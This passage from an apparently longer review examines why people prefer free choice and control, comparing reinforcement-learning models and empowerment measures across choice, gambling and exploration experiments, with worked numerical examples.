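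### A taste for choosing, or a way of learning?

Two kinds of model could explain the preference. Both start from the prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected:

δ = r − Q

new Q = Q + αδ

Here Q is the person's estimate of what a picture is worth, r is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward, and α is the learning rate. The value of a branch comes from the values of the pictures it leads to.

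Munuera and colleagues' model adds a free-choice bonus, ρ, to every outcome on the free branch, so the prediction error becomes r + ρ − Q. A person with a positive ρ likes choosing, whatever reward the picture gives. The researchers also tried a simpler model, with a fixed bias towards the free branch that didn't change the pictures' values, but it fitted people's behaviour less well.

In the other kind of model, which has no bonus, people want only rewards, but they learn faster from a good outcome if they chose the option themselves. Suppose two pictures, one chosen freely and one forced, each give a win, a loss, a win and a loss, in that order. All estimates start at 0.5, and the normal learning rate is 0.2. The third column adds a bonus of 0.1, and the last column doubles the learning rate for wins to 0.4.

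| After | Forced picture | Free picture, with bonus | Free picture, faster learning from wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Loss | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Win | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The person in the last column doesn't enjoy choosing, but will still rate the free picture above its forced twin and so prefer the free branch. More experience won't correct the error. If the picture pays with probability p, a win raises the estimate by α₊(1 − Q) and a loss lowers it by α₋Q, where α₊ and α₋ are the learning rates for wins and losses. On average, these changes cancel out when

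Q = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

When α₊ is twice α₋, the average estimate settles at 0.67 for a picture that gives a reward half the time and at 0.86 for one that does so 75% of the time.

The two models can therefore be very hard to tell apart. In Munuera and colleagues' second experiment, a bonus of 0.13 would make a person indifferent at 88%, but the person would also be indifferent there if they learned 2.4 times as fast from wins as from losses and always took the better free picture. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that the two mechanisms produce similar choices, but they did not fit the learning model to their data, so the success of their bonus model is not evidence against the learning model.

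### Learning more from one's own successes

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) proposed the learning explanation in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*. According to Brown University (2014), the study's 80 participants learned about Japanese characters that won or lost points, with chances of winning from 20% to 80%. They chose freely among some characters and followed instructions for the rest.

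Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015) explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* that the experimenters repeated every choice a participant made in the free set as an instruction in the forced set. A simple learner would therefore give each free character the same value as its forced twin. But when participants later had to pick the character more likely to win, they favoured the free one in all three pairs that won more often than they lost, and had no such preference in the three pairs that mostly lost.

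Cockburn and colleagues suggest that this bias is a by-product of how the brain assigns credit. After a success, the brain has to strengthen only the connections that produced the action. In their model, selecting an action briefly amplifies the dopamine signal that follows an unexpected reward. This helps the right connections change, but it also inflates the value of whatever the person chose.

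They found some support in a gene, DARPP-32, that affects how cells in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, respond to dopamine. People with one variant showed the largest bias for characters that won 80% of the time, and others for those that won 60% of the time. This ties the bias to reward learning but not to the proposed amplifier. Niv and colleagues point out that people may simply pay more attention when they have to earn a reward by choosing correctly than when they are following instructions. More recent brain recordings fit that idea. Schütz-Bosbach (2024) notes in *My choice, my actions* that free choice strengthens the processing of bad feedback as well as good.

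Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020), in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices*, estimated the learning rates directly. They ran four experiments with about a hundred participants, according to ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020). People learned more from gains than from losses after a free choice, but equally from both after a forced one. The pattern was the same whether they chose by pressing a key or by not pressing it, so it seems to depend on the decision rather than the movement.

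Some trials also showed the outcome of the option people hadn't chosen. The journalist Michele Solis reports that in these trials, people learned well from the losses they had avoided. They quickly learned anything that confirmed their choice, so Chambon and colleagues call the pattern a choice-confirmation bias. A bonus for choosing doesn't easily explain this, because it adds nothing to the rejected option. The bias may be useful, since simulated learners with similar learning rates earned the most reward both when rewards were plentiful and when they were scarce.

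### Do people only repeat themselves?

A person who tends to repeat earlier choices, whatever their results, can look like someone who learns too little from losses, because both stay with an option after it disappoints them. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) addressed this by including a tendency to repeat choices in the learning model. Across nine experiments with 363 people, the estimated learning bias shrank but did not disappear.

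Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran show in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* that this correction is too weak. They simulated people who learned equally from wins and losses but tended to repeat their choices. Fitting the combined model to the simulated data still produced a choice-confirmation bias. With a better fitting method, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials per person, whereas these experiments usually have 200 to 400.

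They then compared the bias in ten published experiments with the false bias that repetition alone would produce. Five experiments passed this test when they measured the bias as the difference between the two learning rates, and four passed when they measured it relative to overall learning. Of Chambon and colleagues' four experiments, two passed on each measure but only one on both. The bias was still clear in the ten experiments taken together. So people probably learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices, but a single experiment of the usual size is weak evidence for this.

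Repetition might also contribute to Cockburn and colleagues' result. People learn to choose winning characters more often than losing ones, so a habit of repeating their earlier choices would also favour the winning characters' free-choice twins. This explanation requires the habit to build up from free choices and not from following instructions.

### Cases that separate the two models

The models make different predictions in some situations, even though they agree about most uncertain rewards.

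| Case | Free-choice bonus | Faster learning from chosen wins | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reward | Preference for choosing | No lasting preference | Preferred to choose |
| No feedback | Preference for choosing | No preference | Mixed results |
| Options that mostly lose | Same bias as for winning options, given equal experience | Smaller bias at first, larger in the long run | No bias |
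| Long experience of uncertain rewards | Lasting preference | Lasting preference | Steady preference over about 48 trials |

The most useful test is when a picture is always rewarded, because its estimated value then rises to 1 at any learning rate. After 20 rewards in a row, starting from zero, the estimate is 0.99 with a learning rate of 0.2 and 1.00 with a rate of 0.4, which leaves almost no difference to produce a preference. If people learned very slowly on forced trials, the difference would last longer, but it should still shrink during the test, and Munuera and colleagues found a steady preference. Explaining that result therefore requires a bonus, or something that works like one.

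It also counts against two other explanations. The first is that people rate a pair of pictures by whichever seems better, so they can overrate the pair when luck makes that picture seem better than it is. But luck plays no part when one picture always pays and the other never does. The second is that people sometimes come to like an option more because they chose it, but Munuera and colleagues note that this seems to happen only after a choice between options of similar value.

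Without feedback there are no prediction errors, so learning faster from wins can't create a preference for choice during the experiment. Yet people preferred to have a choice in earlier questionnaires cited by Munuera and colleagues, where the outcomes were imaginary. This preference isn't strong enough to appear everywhere. *The Value of Choice*, by Grüner and Rohde, found the opposite in a large German sample. Participants could take a preselected lottery or choose between two others, and they leaned towards the preselected one, perhaps because it looked like a recommendation or saved them a second decision.

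The result for losing options favours the learning model, but less clearly than it seems to. If every estimate starts at 0.5 and the learning rates are those in the worked example, then after three selections of each character, faster learning from wins inflates the value of one that wins 80% of the time by 0.14 on average, and of one that wins 20% of the time by only 0.05. With unlimited practice, the inflation would be 0.09 and 0.13, so the losing character would gain more. The simple learning rule therefore fits Cockburn and colleagues' data only if people had little experience of the losing characters. But in that case a bonus would also have had less time to build up. An experiment that made people choose losing characters much more often would be a better test.

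The evidence suggests that both mechanisms contribute. Faster learning explains why people overrate particular options they chose, and a bonus explains why they want to choose even when they know exactly what each option pays. However, the bonus in these models is only a number that makes the predictions fit the data. It could represent an intrinsic value or a cached value that people learned over years of getting what they wanted by choosing it.

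### Do people enjoy choosing?

If choosing has value of its own, people might enjoy it. Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, asked 107 students to open 50 boxes of their own choice and 50 boxes that a computer picked. Both rounds gave the same sequence of points. The students then decided which kind of round to do again, and 81% wanted to choose for themselves.

Participants did not think that choosing had earned them more. On average they guessed that they had won 106 points in their own round and 102 in the computer's, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they rated their enjoyment at 6.5 out of 9 when they chose and 5.0 when the computer did, and only the difference in enjoyment predicted which round they wanted to repeat. This is evidence against an explanation based purely on inflated estimates of reward, although a person's guess at their total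 may not reflect the values that guide their choices.

People prefer to choose more reliably than they enjoy choosing. In a later experiment with 199 people, those who began by choosing enjoyed the first round no more than those who began with the computer's picks (5.9 in both groups). A difference appeared only in the second round, when people could compare choosing with not choosing. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, a brain imaging study, also reports no average difference in response between cues that announced a choice and cues that announced none.

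Across six experiments, Shoval and colleagues found that the preference for choosing weakened when people only imagined doing the task, when they did a second mental task alongside it, and when they had to choose on some basis other than their own preferences. They argue that a preference stored from a lifetime of rewarded choices would not change so easily. This argument is a little too strong, because people doing a second task may also be slower to recall a stored value. But the results are evidence against the idea that people receive a fixed bonus whenever they choose.

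### Why some people avoid choosing

In Munuera and colleagues' first experiment, most people chose the free branch more often as rewards became more certain, but a minority chose it less often. These opposite trends offset each other, so the average preference hardly changed.

The researchers explained the minority by a pessimistic way of valuing the free branch, which gives some weight to its worse picture:

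Value of free branch = β × better picture + (1 − β) × worse picture

An optimist has a β of 1 and considers only the better picture. Suppose a pessimist has a β of 0.8, and both people have a bonus of 0.13:

| Free pictures pay | Forced branch | Free branch, optimist | Free branch, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

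The pessimist likes choosing as much as the optimist does, but avoids it when one picture always gives a reward and the other never does, because a mistake would then lose the whole reward. This caution was excessive in the experiment, where the most pessimistic participants avoided the free branch even though they rarely or never selected the worse picture.

For 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free branch overall, the best model included a bonus for choosing. The pessimistic model fitted 16 of all 58 participants best, and 14 of them also needed the bonus. Someone who declines to choose may therefore still value choosing but fear making a mistake more.

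### When the computer swaps the picture

People may like choosing without valuing control. To separate the two, Munuera and colleagues' third experiment weakened the link between what people selected and what they got. The same 36 people took part in the second and third experiments, and they did the third first. Every picture gave a reward 75% of the time, and on the forced branch the computer picked one of the two pictures at random. In some blocks, the computer also swapped the selected picture for the other one on 15% or 30% of trials, on both branches.

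If the outcome is the picture that ends up selected, the free branch gives 1 bit of instrumental divergence with no swaps, 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30%. The forced branch gives none in any block. As swaps rose from none to 30%, people's control over the picture fell by almost 90%, but their preference for the free branch fell only from 69% to about 64%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

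Some results suggested that control mattered. When swaps were common, people were less likely to switch to the free branch after a forced trial, though they returned to it just as often as before after a free trial. The block without swaps always came first, so some participants may have settled on the free branch while it still gave them full control and then stayed there.

The swaps also changed how people responded to rewards. After a free trial without a swap, they tended to stay with a picture that had brought a reward and abandon one that hadn't. After a swap, they mostly repeated their original selection whether or not the trial had brought a reward. Munuera and colleagues suggest that people were trying to keep a sense of control when something threatened it. They also mention the simpler possibility that people learn from the results of their own actions and ignore results that the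 computer caused. This would fit Chambon and colleagues' findings without assuming that people defend their sense of control.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*. The published version says only that choice seeking "may be associated with the desire for control", which fits the evidence better. People wanted to choose for themselves even when their choice had little influence over which picture they got and none over the reward. But the pictures were worth the same to them, so they had little reason to care which one appeared.

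## Do people prefer situations in which their actions make more difference?

Rooms H and Z are based on Mistry and Liljeholm's gambling task, in which token prices change from time to time, so players have a reason to care which colour they get. In either room, players choose freely between two machines, so a liking for free choice gives them no reason to prefer room H.

The 24 students in the first experiment practised on four machines until they could state each machine's odds to within 0.2. Two machines had the odds of H1 and two had the odds of H2. In each of the 36 rounds that followed, the students picked a room containing two of the machines and had to play there six times.

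In 12 of the rounds, one room had two different machines, the other had two identical ones, and every machine was worth $1.70 a play. The students chose the room with different machines much more often than chance (d = 1.02, or an average preference about one standard deviation from indifference). They earned almost the same in both kinds of room, $10.84 and $10.72 a round.

### Did they give up money for control?

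In 16 other rounds the prices were unequal. In the colours used here, green was worth $3, and blue and red were worth $1 and $2 or the reverse. With blue at $1, the rooms pay this much per play:

| Room | First machine | Second machine | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room H (one of each kind) | $1.60 | $2.30 | $1.95 | $2.30 |
| Two good machines | $2.30 | $2.30 | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| Two poor machines | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |

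Mistry and Liljeholm compared the rooms by their averages, which put room H 35 cents above the poor pair and 35 cents below the good pair. The students strongly preferred room H to the poor pair (d = 1.20) but had no reliable preference between room H and the good pair. Mistry and Liljeholm took this asymmetry as a sign that people gave up money for control.

That doesn't follow, because a player in room H can earn as much as the good pair pays, $2.30 a play, by sticking to the better machine. Someone who wanted only money would be indifferent between room H and the good pair and would strongly prefer room H to the poor pair, as the students did.

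The evidence for a preference for control therefore comes from the rounds with equal prices, and even there flexibility had some use. Prices changed in about one round in four, always after the students had committed to a room. If the prices had been equal, the change always made them unequal. A student in room H could then switch to the $2.30 machine, while a student with two identical machines was about equally likely to be stuck at $2.30 or $1.60. This average advantage of 35 cents, one time in four, made room H worth about 9 cents more per play to someone who planned ahead. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if prices had stayed fixed.

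The students also knew the money was imaginary. They could therefore act on a preference for control without losing real money, but they had less reason to plan for price changes.

### When a computer plays the machines

The second experiment used auto-play to check whether people wanted room H only for its variety of colours. Another 24 students chose between playing one room themselves and having the computer play the other. They chose room H over room Z more often when they would play in H themselves (d = 0.49). When the computer would play in H and they would play in Z, they split about evenly.

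This comparison doesn't rule out a taste for variety. Someone who likes both variety and choosing has two reasons to pick room H when they can play it themselves. If the computer plays H, they still have variety as a reason to pick H, but their liking for choosing is now a reason to pick the other room, so they might well pick each room about half the time.

Comparing rooms of the same kind is a better test. If the two tastes are independent, playing for oneself should be as attractive in room Z as in room H. The students wanted to play for themselves more often when both rooms were like H than when both were like Z (d = 0.45), but with so few people the result was only just statistically significant. *The Influence of Schizotypal Traits on the Preference for High Instrumental Divergence* (Liljeholm, Mistry and Koh, 2018) found the same difference among 60 students, with much stronger statistical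 support. This makes variety an unlikely explanation. Planning could still explain the difference, because a computer that only alternates can't take advantage of a price change.

The 60 students showed no detectable preference for playing for themselves when both rooms were like Z. This is hard to reconcile with Munuera and colleagues' finding that people like to choose even when choosing gains them nothing. One possible reason is that the students had learned the odds and knew that the machines in room Z were identical. Another is that choices that make no difference may lose their appeal when real control is also available, as Mistry and Liljeholm suggest happens with variety without control. If so, people who saw only rooms like Z should prefer playing for themselves.

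Liljeholm and colleagues also reported a trade-off between money and control, but their data fit a player who wants only money. When the computer played room H, the room paid only its average payout, and people chose whichever room paid more. When people could play H themselves, they were indifferent between it and a room with two good machines.

They mainly wanted to know whether the preference varies with schizotypal traits, mild forms of experiences associated with schizophrenia. Students who reported more unusual experiences, or less pleasure in life and company, chose room H less often when they could play it themselves (r = −0.29 and −0.33). These traits did not predict how strongly people preferred the better-paid room when the computer played room H, so a general indifference to rewards probably doesn't explain the link.

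### Adding control to the value of a room

Norton and Liljeholm (2020), in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, repeated the task with real money. They analysed data from 26 people, who each played 44 rounds in a brain scanner and received their winnings from one randomly chosen round, up to $15. People again preferred room H more strongly when they would play it themselves.

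Norton and Liljeholm described these choices with a model that adds control to money:

Value of room = expected pay of first machine + expected pay of second machine + w × instrumental divergence

The weight w measures how much a person values control. If prices are equal, divergence is measured in bits and w is 0.5, room H is worth 1.70 + 1.70 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.75, and room Z is worth 3.40.

They compared this model with two others that counted only money. One used the average pay of the two machines. The other allowed for how often each person picked the better-paid machine, which deals with the problem in the 2016 analysis. The comparison used a score that penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. When at least one room offered real control, the model with w fitted best, with an average score of 18.7, compared with 21.1 for the model that allowed for picking the better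 machine and 22.3 for the average-pay model. In the remaining rounds, the average-pay model did slightly better than the model with w, as one would expect if people care about control and not variety.

This is better evidence than the 2016 comparison, but each person made only 14 or 18 choices in the rounds that mattered, too few to measure an individual's w precisely. All three models also calculated the rooms' values from the last known prices. A person who planned for price changes would value room H more than either money-only model predicts, and a positive w could account for the difference. Norton and Liljeholm leave open whether any value of control comes from experience or from evolution, so w could represent a cached value or an intrinsic one.

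### Being ready for an unannounced reward

Gamblers in the casino know the current prices. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) instead considers an agent that knows what its actions do but not yet what will be rewarded. The paper defines the sense of control as how ready the agent is to collect a reward that will be announced later. The agent must decide where to wait, knowing that a randomly chosen state will become the goal and that it will have one step to get there.

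The best place to wait depends on what the agent wants to maximise. If it wants the best chance of a guaranteed reward, it should wait where it can reach the most states with certainty. If it wants the best chance that a reward will be at least possible, it should wait where it might reach the most states, however unlikely each one is. If it wants the most reward on average, it should wait where it has the most distinct actions.

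Their measure, degree-ℓ empowerment, covers all three cases. It starts from the reachability of each possible next state, which is the probability of getting there with the best action for that purpose. The parameter ℓ then adjusts how much certainty matters, and the measure combines the results across states. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe these steps in words, and a simple formula that fits the description is

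Emp_ℓ(s) = Σ [max P(s′ | s, a)]^ℓ

The maximum is over the available actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. Dividing by the number of states would give an average without changing how rooms rank. With ℓ = 1, room H scores 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.7, or slightly fewer than two distinct actions, because both machines can drop green. Values of ℓ above 1 give more weight to reliable outcomes, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, and values below 1 give more weight to having some chance at many outcomes.

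Imagine a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid. A gold coin will appear on one of the eight outer squares, all equally likely. The "sure" room offers two actions, each of which always leads to one particular square. The "spread" room also offers two actions, but each leads at random to one of four squares, and the two sets of squares don't overlap. The "lottery" room offers a single action that leads at random to any of the eight squares.

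| Room | Chance of getting the coin | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spread | 25% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Lottery | 12.5% | 0.125 | 1 | 2.83 |

The sure and spread rooms yield the same number of coins on average. In the sure room, the person can always collect a quarter of the coins but none of the rest. In the spread room, they have a one-in-four chance of collecting each coin.

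With ℓ = 0.5, even the lottery room scores higher than the sure room, although it yields half as many coins and offers no choice. So when ℓ is below 1, more random outcomes can raise the measure, and it no longer reflects only how much difference actions make.

Ordinary empowerment doesn't correspond neatly to one value of ℓ. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) interprets it as the number of states an agent can reach with certainty, which is exact when the result of every action is certain. But the sure and spread rooms both have an empowerment of 1 bit, even though the agent can't reach any square in the spread room with certainty.

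### The gold-collecting game

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested the measure with a game of this kind. On each of 132 trials, the 71 participants said which of two rooms they would rather be in when a coin appeared. The game had 12 rooms, which differed in how many actions they offered and how many squares each action could lead to. Participants knew that the experimenter would pick the best available action once the coin appeared, so they couldn't have preferred a room because they enjoyed choosing the action.

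Degree-ℓ empowerment best described 50 participants and predicted more than 80% of their choices. Another 17 seemed to simply count the available actions. For the remaining four, the best model gave each room a separate value. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* describes a measure built on the same three factors. According to its abstract, the measure also predicted people's preferences when they were preparing to avoid punishments.

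Thirty-two of the 50 favoured possible reach (ℓ below 1) and 18 favoured certain reach (ℓ above 1). Nobody had an ℓ of exactly 1, the value that maximises the expected number of coins. The 17 who counted actions weren't maximising coins either, because their count included actions that do the same thing. For example, nine extra copies of H1 would make room H more attractive to them.

The game shows which kind of readiness people prefer when readiness is useful. It can't show whether they want control for its own sake, because being able to reach more squares could earn them more coins.

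### Why might people prefer different kinds of control?

The room-choice experiments couldn't have revealed this disagreement, because room H scores higher than room Z at every value of ℓ. It scores 1.07 against 0.58 with ℓ = 2, and 2.22 against 1.38 with ℓ = 0.5, so people who want different kinds of control would all choose it. If they had to choose between the sure and spread rooms, their preferences would partly cancel out, and an experimenter who looked only at the average might conclude that people hardly care.

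A low ℓ may also reflect a mistake about the odds. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so a person with an ℓ of 0.5 values a 25% chance as much as someone who wants only coins but believes the chance is 50%, and the two would make the same choices. Asking participants to estimate their chance of getting the coin in each room would help tell them apart.

Participants answered 32 survey questions about locus of control and discomfort with uncertainty. One of four patterns in their answers predicted ℓ fairly well (ρ = 0.45), and people who believed more strongly that they controlled their own lives tended to have a lower ℓ. This link fits both explanations, because these people may like to have some chance at everything or may overrate small chances. Modirshanechi and colleagues say they need more data to examine the relationship.

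A preference for possible reach may also come from situations in which people can try again. If the coin stayed in place and the person had ten attempts from the middle of the grid, the spread room would give a 94% chance of getting it, wherever it was. The sure room would still give only 25%, because extra attempts don't help with squares that neither action can reach. Someone who expects repeated attempts to succeed could reasonably prefer situations like the spread room in everyday life, and might carry that preference into a game that allows only one attempt.

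## Does seeking control explain how people explore and play?

In the gold-collecting game, people already knew what every action did. In everyday life they have to find this out first, often with no prospect of reward, and children do it for fun. Models of exploration explain this by giving an agent an internal reward, but they differ in what they reward. An agent that seeks novelty goes where it has rarely been, while one that seeks information goes where it expects its beliefs to change most. An agent that seeks learning progress goes where its predictions are improving fastest, and one that seeks empowerment goes where its actions have the widest range of reliable effects.

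### Watching static

One example that distinguishes these four is a television showing static. According to *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), the example comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2010 described an agent that gets stuck staring at the screen.

Suppose a viewer watches one pixel that turns black or white at random, and estimates the chance of black as (black frames + 1) / (all frames + 2). After one black frame and one white one, the estimate is 50%, and the next frame moves it by 10 percentage points. After 50 of each, the estimate is still 50%, but the next frame moves it by about half a point. The viewer has almost nothing left to learn, but can't predict the next frame any better than before.

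An information seeker or a seeker of learning progress will therefore eventually lose interest. A novelty seeker may watch forever, because a screen of such pixels almost never shows the same picture twice, but it will also lose interest if it remembers only that the television is on. An empowerment seeker has no reason to watch, since nothing it does changes the picture.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also considers an agent with a remote control that can turn the noise on. An agent that seeks empowerment gains 1 bit of it from a button that switches static on and off, and 3 bits from buttons for eight clear channels. It gains none if every button jumps to a random channel, though an agent that seeks novelty would keep pressing the buttons.

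An empowerment seeker may ignore everything it hasn't tried, as well as noise. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) simulated agents in a grid with deadly lava and with ice on which they slid at random. The information seeker discovered the most squares but often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The empowerment seeker never died, because it stayed where it started. Its model treated all outcomes of an untried action as equally likely, so untried actions all looked the same and unexplored squares seemed to offer no control. An agent rewarded for the sum of information and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after recognising it.

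*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* proposes a different remedy, rewarding an agent for improving its estimate of its own influence. Such an agent would try an unfamiliar lever to find out whether it works, while an agent that seeks only empowerment would stay with the levers it knows.

### Do people watch the static?

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 57 people a task similar to a noisy television. Participants clicked one of three disks to move between pictures, looking for those that paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Six pictures formed a route to a prize. Fifty others formed a noisy region, where two of the disks led to a random picture in the region and the third led back to the route. In practice, each person could reach only one of the three prizes.

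People whose prize was 2 francs kept returning to the noisy region over four more rounds, with no sign of tiring. That was reasonable, since a better prize might have been there. But some people who had already found the 4-franc prize also went back, although there was nothing better to find. Most participants could draw the route correctly afterwards, so they weren't simply lost. A novelty-seeking model described their choices best, followed by an information-seeking model.

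The researchers didn't test an empowerment model, but we can calculate its prediction. On the route, the three disks lead to three different places, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. In the noisy region, two of the disks do the same thing, which leaves 1 bit. Someone who wanted control over the next step should have preferred the route, so control was probably not the main attraction here.

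### Twenty-nine thousand alchemists

The best-known evidence that people seek empowerment comes from Little Alchemy 2, an online game with no prizes. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 people, who tried 4.7 million combinations of elements. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements, and nine players found all 720. The researchers scored each element by how many elements it can help make. "Human", which players get from clay and life, leads to 83 others, including "love" and "ninja". "Alien", which they get from space and life, leads only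 to "UFO".

Players were more likely to use a new element straight away if it had a high score. Recent high-scoring finds also made them more likely to keep playing, but recent success in itself made them more likely to stop. Brändle and colleagues suggest that people like to stop after a success, and that they quit soon after finding an element they can't build on.

Players can't know the true scores, so the researchers approximated their intuitions with two neural networks. These used the meanings of the words to predict whether a combination would work and what it would make:

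Value of combination = P(it works) × Σ P(result) × score of result

Suppose a combination has a 50% chance of working. When it works, it makes "human" 80% of the time and "alien" 20% of the time. Its value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1) = 33.3.

The rival model, an uncertainty seeker, favours elements the player has rarely used. It gives each element the value √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used that element. After 100 attempts, an unused element has a value of 2.1 and one used eight times has a value of 0.7.

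Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player chose with a random one that the same player could have tried. A mixture of the two models predicted the choices best, with a weight of 0.38 on empowerment and 0.22 on uncertainty. The uncertainty weight is hard to interpret because the analysis couldn't fully distinguish uncertainty seeking from random choice. Players also had a strong habit of reusing elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves elements in the play area after a failed combination. The weight on empowerment was almost unchanged when the analysis accounted for this habit.

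A bigger problem is that only combinations that work can lead to further ones, so a player who just wanted the next attempt to succeed would also tend to choose high-scoring combinations. The researchers therefore compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures. The weight on empowerment was then 0.08. This analysis used the true scores instead of the networks' predictions, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but much of the original effect was probably a preference for combinations that work. The remaining effect is small, but with so many players it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

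### When the words lose their meaning

The researchers then built two smaller games using the rules of an earlier version of Little Alchemy. One kept the words and pictures, while the other used scrambled pictures and names such as "Fold" and "Vode". About a hundred people played each game, earning 10 cents for every element they found.

| | Meaningful words | Meaningless words |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
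| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

So people rely on what they know about the world to tell which elements will be useful. The result doesn't show that they stopped wanting useful elements when the words lost their meaning, because someone who wanted "human" as much as before couldn't have known that it was now called "Vode".

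### Empowerment, or a count of useful parts?

Brändle and colleagues' score simplifies the formal concept of empowerment. Formal empowerment is a property of a whole situation, such as a player's entire inventory, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. If a player can already make 50 new elements and adding "human" makes 20 more possible, empowerment rises from log₂ 51 to log₂ 71, or by 0.48 bits, counting failure as one more outcome. For a player who could make only five new elements before, the same addition raises empowerment by 2.1 bits. The score for "human" is 83 in both cases because it counts everything "human" could ever make, including elements that need partners the player hasn't found.

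The game also doesn't test the half of empowerment that measures how reliably actions produce their results, because every combination always gives the same result. Having more possibilities therefore always means having more control, and players would want "human" whether they loved variety or control.

Someone trying to complete the collection should also make "human" early, because it leads to so many entries. A good fit between the score and people's choices can therefore show that they look beyond the next result, but not why.

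Limiting the number of attempts in the game would help show whether players like having a choice or only want to collect more items. Suppose a player has two attempts left, knows all the recipes and has all the other items they need. They can make "human" and then one of its 83 products, or "alien" and then "UFO". Either way the collection grows by two, so a collector should be indifferent, while someone who likes having a choice should prefer "human". (They might also prefer "human" because they would rather end up with a ninja than a UFO.) The existing data can't provide this test because players decided for themselves when to stop.

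### Exploring a survival game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to the formal one. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. Players can gather wood, build tools, fight and sleep, and the researchers recorded which of the game's "achievements" each person reached. They compared the players with AI agents that had trained on the game for a million steps, some of them rewarded for visiting varied states or for finding new ones.

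Lidayan and colleagues calculated three quantities for each player. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were. Information gain measured how many new combinations of situation and action the player tried. For empowerment, they used the player's own record of what each action had done to calculate the channel capacity between actions and outcomes in each situation, then added up these capacities. People with higher entropy and empowerment reached more achievements, but people with higher information gain did not. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising. They suggest that explorers should look for variety first and control later.

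The link with empowerment comes partly from how the study measured it. Situations that a player never explored counted as offering almost no control, so a player's total empowerment rises whenever they discover an action that works. Achievements in Crafter also record changes that players can make, so someone who made a pickaxe by accident would score higher on both empowerment and achievements. The study therefore shows that successful explorers end up with more known control, but not that they were looking for it. The comparison with AI agents doesn't show this either, because none of the agents had been trained to seek empowerment.

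Some players talked to themselves, and their comments suggest another motive, which is to reach particular goals. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who mentioned a goal more often, such as "I need meat!", reached many more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. But a child who sets one goal after another will gain control along the way without seeking it for its own sake.

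### Machines that make stars

Little Alchemy can't separate control from variety, but *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) does so with three imaginary machines. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot, and dropping a star into a slot turned it into another star. The first machine always made stars of the same size, so its output was reliable but didn't vary. The second made a star that matched the size of the slot. The third made stars of random sizes, so its output varied but couldn't be controlled. Only the second machine had any empowerment (1.58 bits).

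Eighty children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched each machine make nine stars, then had to make things they hadn't seen before. To make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new extra-small slot on the matching machine. To make hats of three sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Many also worked out that the matching machine should control the brightness of a light bulb. They rarely used the random machine, although it could have made every size. People therefore treated a reliable match between actions and varied results as a sign that a machine would be useful.

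In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine gave control over size but made brightness random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults picked the one that controlled size. So even young children can ignore a striking change they can't control.

People could make these choices without liking control, because anyone who has to make a star needs a machine they can control. The first study also asked people which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, and which they would keep to play with.

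| Chose the matching machine | For work | For play |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 49% | 31% |
| Adults | 75% | 59% |

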